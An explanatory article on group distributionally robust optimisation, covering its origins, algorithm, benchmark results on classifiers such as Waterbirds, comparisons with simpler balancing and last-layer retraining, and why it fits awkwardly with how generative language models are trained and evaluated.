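# Group distributionally robust optimisation and its limits in training generative language models

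## What does group DRO minimise, and what is a language model trained to do?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model to do well on the group of examples where it does worst, rather than on average. Developers first divide the training data into groups, for example by topic, language or some feature of a photograph. Training then tries to minimise the highest average loss among those groups, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the method to neural networks that sort photographs and pairs of sentences into a few classes. Generative language models write text of any length, and they learn in several stages, only some of which resemble that setting.

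### A classifier that fails on a rare group

A classifier assigns each input one label from a list. Its training data often contain a spurious correlation, a link between an irrelevant feature and the right label that holds in most of the examples but not in general. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study such a link under controlled conditions. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, and the classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

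A model that classifies by background alone gets about 95% of these images right. A model that misclassifies all 56 images of waterbirds on land and no others gets 98.8% right, so a high average can hide complete failure on one group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model the ordinary way and measured its accuracy on new images. It averaged 97.3% with the groups weighted as in the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups.

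Two datasets not built for the purpose showed the same pattern. In one, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In the other, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nobody" are so common in the contradictions that a model can use them as a shortcut. This misleads the model on the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

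### From the average loss to the worst group's loss

The usual loss for a classifier is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01.

Average training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ with the smallest mean loss over all *n* training examples. Suppose the data fall into *m* groups with n₁, …, nₘ examples, and let L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) stand for the mean loss on each. The overall mean is then

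(n₁/n) L₁(θ) + … + (nₘ/n) Lₘ(θ).

Each group counts in proportion to its size. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land carry a weight of about 0.012, and average training has little to gain from them. Group DRO replaces the weighted sum with a maximum:

choose θ to minimise max { L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) }.

Minimising the largest group loss is equivalent to minimising the worst expected loss over all mixtures of the groups. Suppose that after training the model will meet the same groups in unknown proportions q₁, …, qₘ, which are non-negative and sum to one. Its expected loss on that mixture is q₁L₁(θ) + … + qₘLₘ(θ). This is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on the worst group. Finding a model's worst expected loss over infinitely many mixtures therefore only requires comparing its *m* group losses.

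In an invented example, groups A, B and C make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the training data. Model 1 has losses of 0.10, 0.40 and 2.00 on the three groups, and Model 2 has losses of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.50.

| Share of A, B and C | Loss of Model 1 | Loss of Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8%, 2% (training data) | 0.162 | 0.263 |
| One third each | 0.833 | 0.367 |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 1.200 | 0.425 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 2.000 | 0.500 |

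Average training selects Model 1, while group DRO selects Model 2, whose loss stays at or below 0.50 for any mixture of the groups. If the proportions never change, that protection brings no benefit, and Model 2 has a higher average loss than Model 1 on the current data.

The corner argument holds for one model at a time, so it does not justify training on group C alone. Doing so would let the losses on A and B rise until one of them became the maximum. The best model often has two or more groups tied for the highest loss. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues therefore keeps non-negative group weights that sum to one and shifts them step by step towards the groups with high loss.

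The guarantee covers only changes in how common each group is, and assumes that the kinds of examples within each group stay the same. If later images of waterbirds on land show species missing from the training images, no mixture of the four groups describes them. And because training can use only the average loss on the available examples, a low average on 56 images may be a poor guide to the loss on the next thousand.

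### Where the idea came from

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The goal is to find the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst probability distribution in a set chosen by the modeller. If the set contains only one distribution, this is ordinary average-case optimisation. It becomes classical robust optimisation, which minimises the loss from the single worst outcome, when the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues consider classical robust optimisation overly conservative for many practical uses.

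Researchers have spent much of the field's history looking for something between those extremes. Early work allowed every distribution with a given mean, variance or other moments, but very different distributions can share the same moments. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed instead allowing all the distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data, a set called a ball. A larger radius makes the method more cautious, and a radius of zero leaves only the distribution of the observed data.

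Minimising the worst-case loss over a ball around the training data amounts to a game in which an imaginary adversary reweights individual examples to make the loss as high as the radius allows, and the learner picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for classification this game gains the learner almost nothing. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the adversary does best by shifting weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and how much this raises the error depends only on the original error rate. Unless the adversary can push the error to 100%, the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, and average training already aims for that classifier. Hu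 and colleagues reached a similar result for the smooth losses used to train classifiers in practice, where the game also makes training more sensitive to outliers.

They traced the failure partly to the adversary being able to weight each example separately. They proposed that the user sort the examples into groups and that the adversary change only each group's share. They tested this with simple linear models, using the classes as groups and allowing class proportions to shift by a set amount. On a dataset called letter, the worst-case error was 36.6% with average training, 34.7% with the unrestricted ball and 22.5% with groups, while the error on the original proportions rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. On another dataset, satimage, using groups gave the same worst-case error as average training.

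Online services often don't know which group each user belongs to, so Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, kept the ball instead of sorting examples into groups. They were concerned with products such as speech recognisers, where people with minority accents meet more errors, give up, and so supply less data for the next round of training. They showed that if every group makes up at least a share α of the users, the worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball of radius (1/α − 1)² is an upper limit on each group's loss, even when nobody knows who belongs to it. The radius is 16 for a group of 20% and 9,801 for a group of 1%. A ball that large includes many distributions that match no actual group of people. The limit is loosest when a group with a low average loss contains a few examples with very high losses, because training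 then concentrates on those few. Noisy or malicious data can also look like a minority group.

Hashimoto and colleagues linked the worst-group aim to John Rawls's difference principle, which favours whatever arrangement is best for the worst-off. They conceded that the aim is open to the same objections as the principle, including extreme aversion to risk. They also ran an early test on text, in which crowd workers retyped tweets with the help of a next-word suggester. Among workers given tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect in the simulation, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not capture.

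In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) pointed out that if reweighting is unrestricted and the worst case can be any subset of sentences, it will consist of the strangest ones, including the ungrammatical. A model that guards against that subset gives probability to sentences nobody should write. Oren and colleagues used topics as groups instead. The version by Sagawa and colleagues has no ball and allows any mixture of the named groups, however far it is from the training proportions. With four groups, the adversary has three free numbers to set, instead of one for nearly every image.

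### What the original setting takes for granted

The classifiers in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments choose between two labels for images and among three for sentence pairs. Each input has one correct label, so predictions are trivial to check. The groups are just as simple to define. For each task, the researchers named one misleading attribute (background, gender, or the presence of a negation word) and crossed it with the label, which gave four or six groups in the main experiments.

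Every training example has a group as well as a label. The model does not see the group at test time, just as it would not in use, since a person who submits a photograph does not also describe the background. One model therefore has to serve all the groups without being told which group an example belongs to. The researchers still need group labels on their test data to calculate worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

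Taking a maximum over groups makes sense only if the groups' losses are comparable. A loss of 0.5 on waterbirds and a loss of 0.5 on landbirds must indicate about the same room for improvement, or the maximum will pick out a group that is merely hard. This is a fair assumption for clear photographs of birds, but it is doubtful for text, because some kinds of text are less predictable than others however good the model is.

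When a classifier chooses from a short list of labels, its loss is also closely tied to what people care about, its error rate. If it picks the label to which it gives the highest probability, then whenever it is wrong, the correct label had a probability of at most one half, and the log loss on that example was at least 0.69. A group with an average loss of 0.069 therefore has an error rate of at most 10%, and lowering the loss on the worst group lowers the upper bound on its error rate. A language model's loss is not tied as directly to the quality of what it writes.

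### How a language model is trained

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The number of tokens per word varies. Most English words in the book's examples are single tokens, but a German title of 12 words has 27 tokens.

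The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log loss of a text is the sum of the log losses of its tokens. In the example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and the next token, "the", has a probability of 0.77. Together they have a probability of 0.34 and a log loss of 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08. Longer texts have smaller probabilities, so researchers usually divide the log loss by the number of tokens, which here gives 0.54. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 1.7. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

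The Waterbirds problem also appears in language modelling, where it shows up in perplexity. Oren and colleagues trained a language model only on reviews from the website Yelp and measured a perplexity of 32 on reviews. When they trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Training on the average loss had favoured news, the more common topic, over reviews.

Each token prediction is a classification, with the entire vocabulary as the labels. During training the correct label is always available, because it is the next token in the training text. The model receives a loss for its prediction, then continues from the correct token whatever it predicted. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training simple, but the model trains only on text that someone else wrote, whereas in use it has to continue from its own earlier choices, including mistakes. Generating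 text also allows far more possible answers than an ordinary classification task. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of twenty tokens, and for most requests many of them would be acceptable.

A language model is trained in stages that do not all optimise the same thing. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, such as web pages, books, code and academic papers, by minimising the average log loss under teacher forcing. Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, usually comes next. It uses the same loss, but the data are requests paired with good responses.

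Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person (or sometimes another model) has marked one answer as better. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, fine-tunes the language model on the pairs themselves. In both approaches, the data record only which answer was judged better, not a single correct text.

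Reinforcement learning with checkable answers differs even more from training a classifier. It suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule or a test can check an answer. The model writes complete answers, called rollouts, and a program scores them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) divides the work between a generator, which produces the rollouts, and a trainer, which uses them to update the model. The updates make high-scoring rollouts more probable, so the model learns from its own text instead of imitating a reference answer token by token. One such method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. Those rollouts form the "group" in its name, which is unrelated to the groups in group DRO.

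Recent open models follow this outline with variations. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, divides base-model training into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning follow. In a comparison of open models, *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before preference training, and that one version of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without any training on example answers.

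## How does group DRO train a classifier, and how well does it work?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each lowering the loss on a few examples. To lower the worst group's loss, an earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues found the group with the highest loss at each step and trained on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable under some settings and instead gave each group a weight that shifts gradually during training.

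### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm keeps track of the model's parameters θ and the group weights q₁, …, qₘ. Each step updates both:

1. Pick one of the *m* groups at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size chosen in advance.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they again sum to one.
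4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

Each time a group with high losses is sampled, its weight rises, so later training on that group counts for more. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used small batches instead of single examples. The extra bookkeeping added less than 5% to the running time, because most of that time is spent computing losses and gradients.

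Suppose that group A has a loss of 0.2 and group B a loss of 1.0, that both start with a weight of 0.5, and that η is 0.5. For simplicity, this example updates both groups in every round, as in the rule given by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Multiplying A's weight by exp(0.1) gives 0.553, and multiplying B's by exp(0.5) gives 0.824. Dividing both by their total of 1.377 gives new weights of about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed fixed, each round would multiply the ratio of B's weight to A's by exp(0.4). After ten rounds, the ratio would be about 55 to 1, and B would hold 98% of the weight.

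In real training, B's loss falls as the model improves on B, and A may become the worse group. The weights lag behind this change because they depend on the sum of all past losses. If A and B swapped losses after the tenth round, their weights would take ten more rounds to become equal again. A smaller step size makes the weights steadier but slower to react. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses η = 0.1, at which B would need fifty rounds to reach 98% of the weight.

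### What the convergence guarantee covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss. Let ε be the amount by which the worst-group loss of the trained model exceeds the lowest value that any allowed parameters could reach. The trained model here is the average of the parameters over all T steps. Then the expected value of ε is at most

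2m √( 10 (B₁² B₂² + B₃² log m) / T ),

where B₁ limits the size of the parameter vector, B₂ limits how steeply the loss can change with the parameters, and B₃ limits the loss itself. Because T is under a square root, halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

The proof requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which means that the loss halfway between two parameter settings is never higher than the average of the losses at those settings. The log loss of a linear classifier is convex, but that of a neural network generally is not. The bound therefore does not cover the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained, although they found that the algorithm worked well on them.

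The number of examples needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to *m*² log *m*, where *m* is the number of groups, because the factor *m* stands outside the square root in the formula. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) attributed the extra factor to noisy gradients and reduced the requirement to *m* log *m*. That is close to the minimum for any algorithm, which grows in proportion to *m*. If everything else stays the same, going from 4 groups to 64 multiplies the older bound by 768 and the newer one by 48.

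One algorithm from Zhang and colleagues draws an example from every group at each step, which makes the gradients less noisy. Another draws a single example per step and updates the weights with a bandit method, a technique for choosing repeatedly among options when only the chosen option's result is visible. They also considered the case where some groups have far less data than others, and proposed minimising the average loss of the *k* worst groups when a single outlier would otherwise dominate. Their proofs assume convexity too. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) bases its procedure for training without privacy protection on these algorithms.

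### Why fixed weights may not be enough

A simpler method would choose the weights once, for instance in inverse proportion to group size, and then minimise the weighted average loss. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the robust model always minimises the weighted average loss for some set of fixed weights. They also constructed an example with a non-convex loss, two data points and a one-parameter model, in which no fixed weights work. The table follows their example, except that the two losses of zero are invented to simplify the arithmetic.

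| Parameter setting | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The middle setting has the lowest worst-case loss, and its weighted average loss is 0.6 whatever the weights are. The weighted average equals the weight on point 2 at the left setting and the weight on point 1 at the right setting. Since the weights sum to one, at least one of them is 0.5 or less, so the left or right setting always has a lower weighted average than the middle. This could not happen with convex losses, because the setting halfway between left and right would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point.

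The example proves that fixed weights can fail, but it cannot show how often they fail for real networks. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the robust problem first, and weighting groups by inverse size is only a rule of thumb.

### Why a perfect fit leaves nothing to improve

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with average training on Waterbirds, which they had built, and on two existing datasets, CelebA (celebrity faces) and MultiNLI (sentence pairs). They started from networks already trained on general data, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. With standard settings, they continued training for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.

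By then every model classified at least 99.0% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. When every group's training loss is close to zero, so are the average loss and the worst-group loss, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. On new examples from CelebA, however, both methods got only 41.1% right in the worst group. A large network can fit a small group by memorising its few examples while still relying on the spurious correlation elsewhere.

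Regularisation makes it harder for a model to memorise the training examples. One form favours small parameters by adding λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001, the usual value for ResNet-50, to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another form, early stopping, ends training before the model fits all the training examples. They stopped after one epoch for the images and three for the sentence pairs. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples, in per cent.

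| Dataset | Regularisation | Average training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

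A regularised model cannot fit every example, so the training objective affects which examples it gets wrong. On the Waterbirds training set with the strong penalty, training to minimise average loss reached 97.6% accuracy overall but only 35.7% on its worst group, while group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst group. Regularisation had also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's worst-group accuracy carried over to the test images. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values of λ, but the results were similar to or worse than those without a penalty, so only early stopping worked there.

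The largest gaps in the table, such as 6.7% against 86.0%, overstate what a developer would gain by switching to group DRO from a well-chosen model trained to minimise average loss. They are large partly because the worst-group accuracy of average-loss training on the images fell as regularisation got stronger.

Sagawa and colleagues concluded that group DRO brought no improvement in the runs with standard settings. That describes the results on CelebA and MultiNLI but matches those on Waterbirds poorly. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with average training. In a later comparison, they put the sampling error for this group at about two percentage points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. Both networks fit their training data perfectly, but such networks can still disagree about new images, and the group weights may have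 influenced which one the training reached.

Zhai and colleagues later developed a theory of when the weights stop affecting the final model. It covers any method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, including methods that change the weights during training. The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change the multiples, but the total change to the parameters is always a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters that training can reach from a given start fits all the data. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at those parameters, as does training on the unweighted average loss.

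They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Average training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. For very wide neural networks, they proved that the difference between the methods' predictions approaches zero as the width grows, provided that the example weights converge to positive values and training continues indefinitely. Regularisation changes this only if it is strong enough to lower training performance noticeably, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues had seen. Real networks have limited width and train for a limited time, so exceptions such as Waterbirds don't contradict the theory.

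### Correcting for group size and comparing the tuned methods

Small groups suffer more from memorising than large ones. In the Waterbirds model that combined group DRO with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test images for the smallest group, and by 1.0 for the largest. Two groups with the same training loss can therefore have very different losses on new data. Sagawa and colleagues added a rough allowance for this to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

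choose θ to minimise max over groups g of { L_g(θ) + C / √n_g }.

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and the developer chooses C by trying several values. With C = 2, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two groups therefore count equally when the smaller group's training loss is about 0.23 lower. Adding these terms to average training would change nothing, because they do not depend on the parameters and so would only add a constant to the mean.

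On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. C has to be chosen carefully, because at C = 4 the small groups in Waterbirds did better at the expense of the large ones.

For their final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tried a range of penalties and stopping times for each method and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. They also included upweighting, which trains on the ordinary loss but draws examples from every group equally often. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent, with average accuracies in brackets.

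| Dataset | Average training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

Group DRO had the best worst-group accuracy on all three datasets but lost between 1.4 and 3.5 points of average accuracy. On the two image datasets, upweighting alone achieved more than 85% of the gain in worst-group accuracy. The changing weights made a large difference only on MultiNLI, where upweighting did worse than average training on both measures. Sagawa and colleagues thought that upweighting had put too much emphasis on the rare group.

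### How simple balancing compares

Idrissi and colleagues ran a more demanding version of this comparison. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, trained each combination five times, and again selected models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Besides sampling the groups equally often, they tested an even cruder method, which randomly discards data until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. They also added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the misleading attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity such as a religion. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

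| Dataset | Average training | Equal sampling | Discarding data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

The three methods that use group labels in training showed a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI. Discarding data took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO.

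With better tuning, average training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reported 63.7%. The advantage of group DRO shrank from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA, but only from 11 to 10 on MultiNLI. The benefit of group DRO for classifiers is therefore best supported on sentence pairs, while much of its apparent lead on images was due to a weak baseline.

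Negation words appear in the second sentence of only about 7% of the MultiNLI pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggested that this makes them a mild distraction, and a classifier still has to learn other features to do well. Balancing the groups by discarding data keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, which hurts the classifier more than removing the distraction helps it. Group DRO can shift emphasis between groups by a smaller amount while using all the data. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the results from the image datasets, where the misleading attribute is present in nearly every example and a small balanced sample is enough.

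Discarding data also depends less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues chose only from weakly regularised models, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling, but by only 1.5 for discarding data. The behaviour of linear classifiers may explain why. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, unregularised training on the log loss moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, and the examples nearest to that boundary determine where it lies. Changing the weight of those examples does not move it, but removing some of them can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for widest-margin classifiers, discarding data to balance the groups can lower the worst group's error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

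### Doing without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but the labels don't have to be perfect. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as glasses and an oval face. Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy, measured on the original four groups, was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training also used those four groups and 37.8% when training minimised average loss under the same penalty.

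Often nobody has recorded a suitable attribute, so several methods try to find the neglected examples from the model's own mistakes. Just Train Twice, one of the best known, first trains an ordinary model for a few epochs. It then adds extra copies of every training example that this model got wrong and trains a second model on the enlarged set. The idea is that a briefly trained model relies on the spurious correlation, so its errors should fall mostly on examples where the correlation fails. When Idrissi and colleagues reran the method, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1% over the four datasets, compared with 73.5% for well-tuned average training and 76.2% for drawing from each class equally often. The differences between these three were not statistically significant.

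Such methods usually still need group labels for a validation set. Without them, a developer must choose settings by average accuracy, which lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points for group DRO and 19.7 for Just Train Twice in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. *ProME* (2026), which proposes another way to train without group labels, lists group DRO among the methods that need them for the training data and Just Train Twice among those that use them only for validation. It also includes a combination that uses no group labels at either stage, in which a procedure called XRM infers the groups and group DRO then trains on them.

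### Retraining only the last layer

A network may be able to recognise the bird but still give too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. A network trained to minimise average loss had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained on data with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the grey ones.

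The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier that combines the features computed by the earlier layers. In a method they called deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Its worst-group accuracy, with the figure they listed for group DRO in brackets, was 92.9% (91.4%) on Waterbirds, 88.3% (88.9%) on CelebA, 74.7% (77.7%) on MultiNLI and 70.1% (69.9%) on CivilComments. Three of the group DRO figures are identical to the results of Sagawa and colleagues, so they were probably not a new run under matched conditions. Deep feature reweighting also trained its last layer on a group-balanced part of the validation data, which group DRO used only to choose settings. Even so, deep feature reweighting needs group labels for far fewer examples and trains in minutes.

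The benefit of last-layer retraining seems to come mostly from the balanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data at each stage constant. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. Their measurements did not support their initial suspicion that retraining had some special effect on how the network separates the classes.

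Hill and colleagues gave the same explanation for automatic feature reweighting, a version that needs no group labels for retraining. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gives to the correct class and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. The original model does badly on minority examples, so the weighting tends to balance the groups.

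Re-training only the last layer depends on the earlier layers having learned the right features, which is plausible for networks already trained on millions of images but less certain for others. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but left the models susceptible to spurious correlations.

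### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In most newer comparisons, group DRO still improves on average training, but it is rarely the best method. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) compares methods on an income prediction task in which one group, Black people earning over $50,000, makes up about 1% of the data. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for average training, 3% for a robust method that does not use groups, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the paper's own method. The new method's lead over group DRO is smaller than its reported uncertainty of six points.

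The guarantee of group DRO does not cover changes in what a group contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests such a change on Waterbirds by varying the mix of species inside the minority group between training and testing. Most of the existing methods in the comparison lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, while the proposed method, which also guards against changes within groups, kept its accuracy high.

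*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests group DRO under the harshest conditions, chosen to imitate medical and other safety-critical uses, where data are scarce. In eight of its nine settings, the training set had 800 images, with only 8 in each minority group. The ninth used a real collection of microscope images of ovarian follicles. The study applied group DRO and several other corrections to the same networks, which average training had already biased. The original procedure instead uses group DRO for the whole of training on the task.

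Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine settings, but the gains varied widely. In two versions of a task that asks whether tissue contains cancer, with the hospital's staining colour as the misleading feature, it rose from 9.2% to 53.9% and from 42.1% to 75.6%, the latter being the best result of any method. In two versions of the hair-colour task the gains were 1.2 and 2.4 points, and in one task on smiling faces worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

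Group DRO beat last-layer retraining in seven settings, although Delzer and Bender noted that they had put retraining at a disadvantage by reusing training images instead of holding some back. Newer methods achieved most of the top results. The most consistent of these generates altered versions of an image that change the model's decision. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too, and if it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data. In the experiments, the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so this method had a source of information that group DRO lacked.

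Scarce data also made the choice of hyperparameters less reliable. In the eight artificial settings, the validation sets contained only two images per minority group, so a single image could change that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Delzer and Bender then repeated the tests without known groups, using an automated tool that clusters images by the parts the model relied on. In four of the nine settings, they could not get group labels good enough to run group DRO.

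## Can the losses of different kinds of text be compared?

Group DRO relies on losses being comparable between groups. A good enough classifier could bring the loss on clear photographs close to zero in every group, but no language model can do the same for text. After "The capital of France is", almost every writer continues with "Paris", but after "For dinner we had", dozens of words are plausible. Even a perfect model must spread its probability over those words, so its log loss stays well above zero. If one group of texts is less predictable than another, the model's loss on that group may be higher even when it has almost nothing left to learn about it.

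### The part of the loss that no model can remove

The expected log loss on a group of texts splits exactly into two parts, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out:

log loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence.

The entropy is the loss of an ideal model that assigns every continuation its true probability. It is called the irreducible loss because it depends only on the text, so training cannot reduce it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Suppose the next word is "red" or "blue" with equal chances. The entropy is then 0.69. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "blue" 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.20. The additional 0.51 is the KL divergence, which training can remove.

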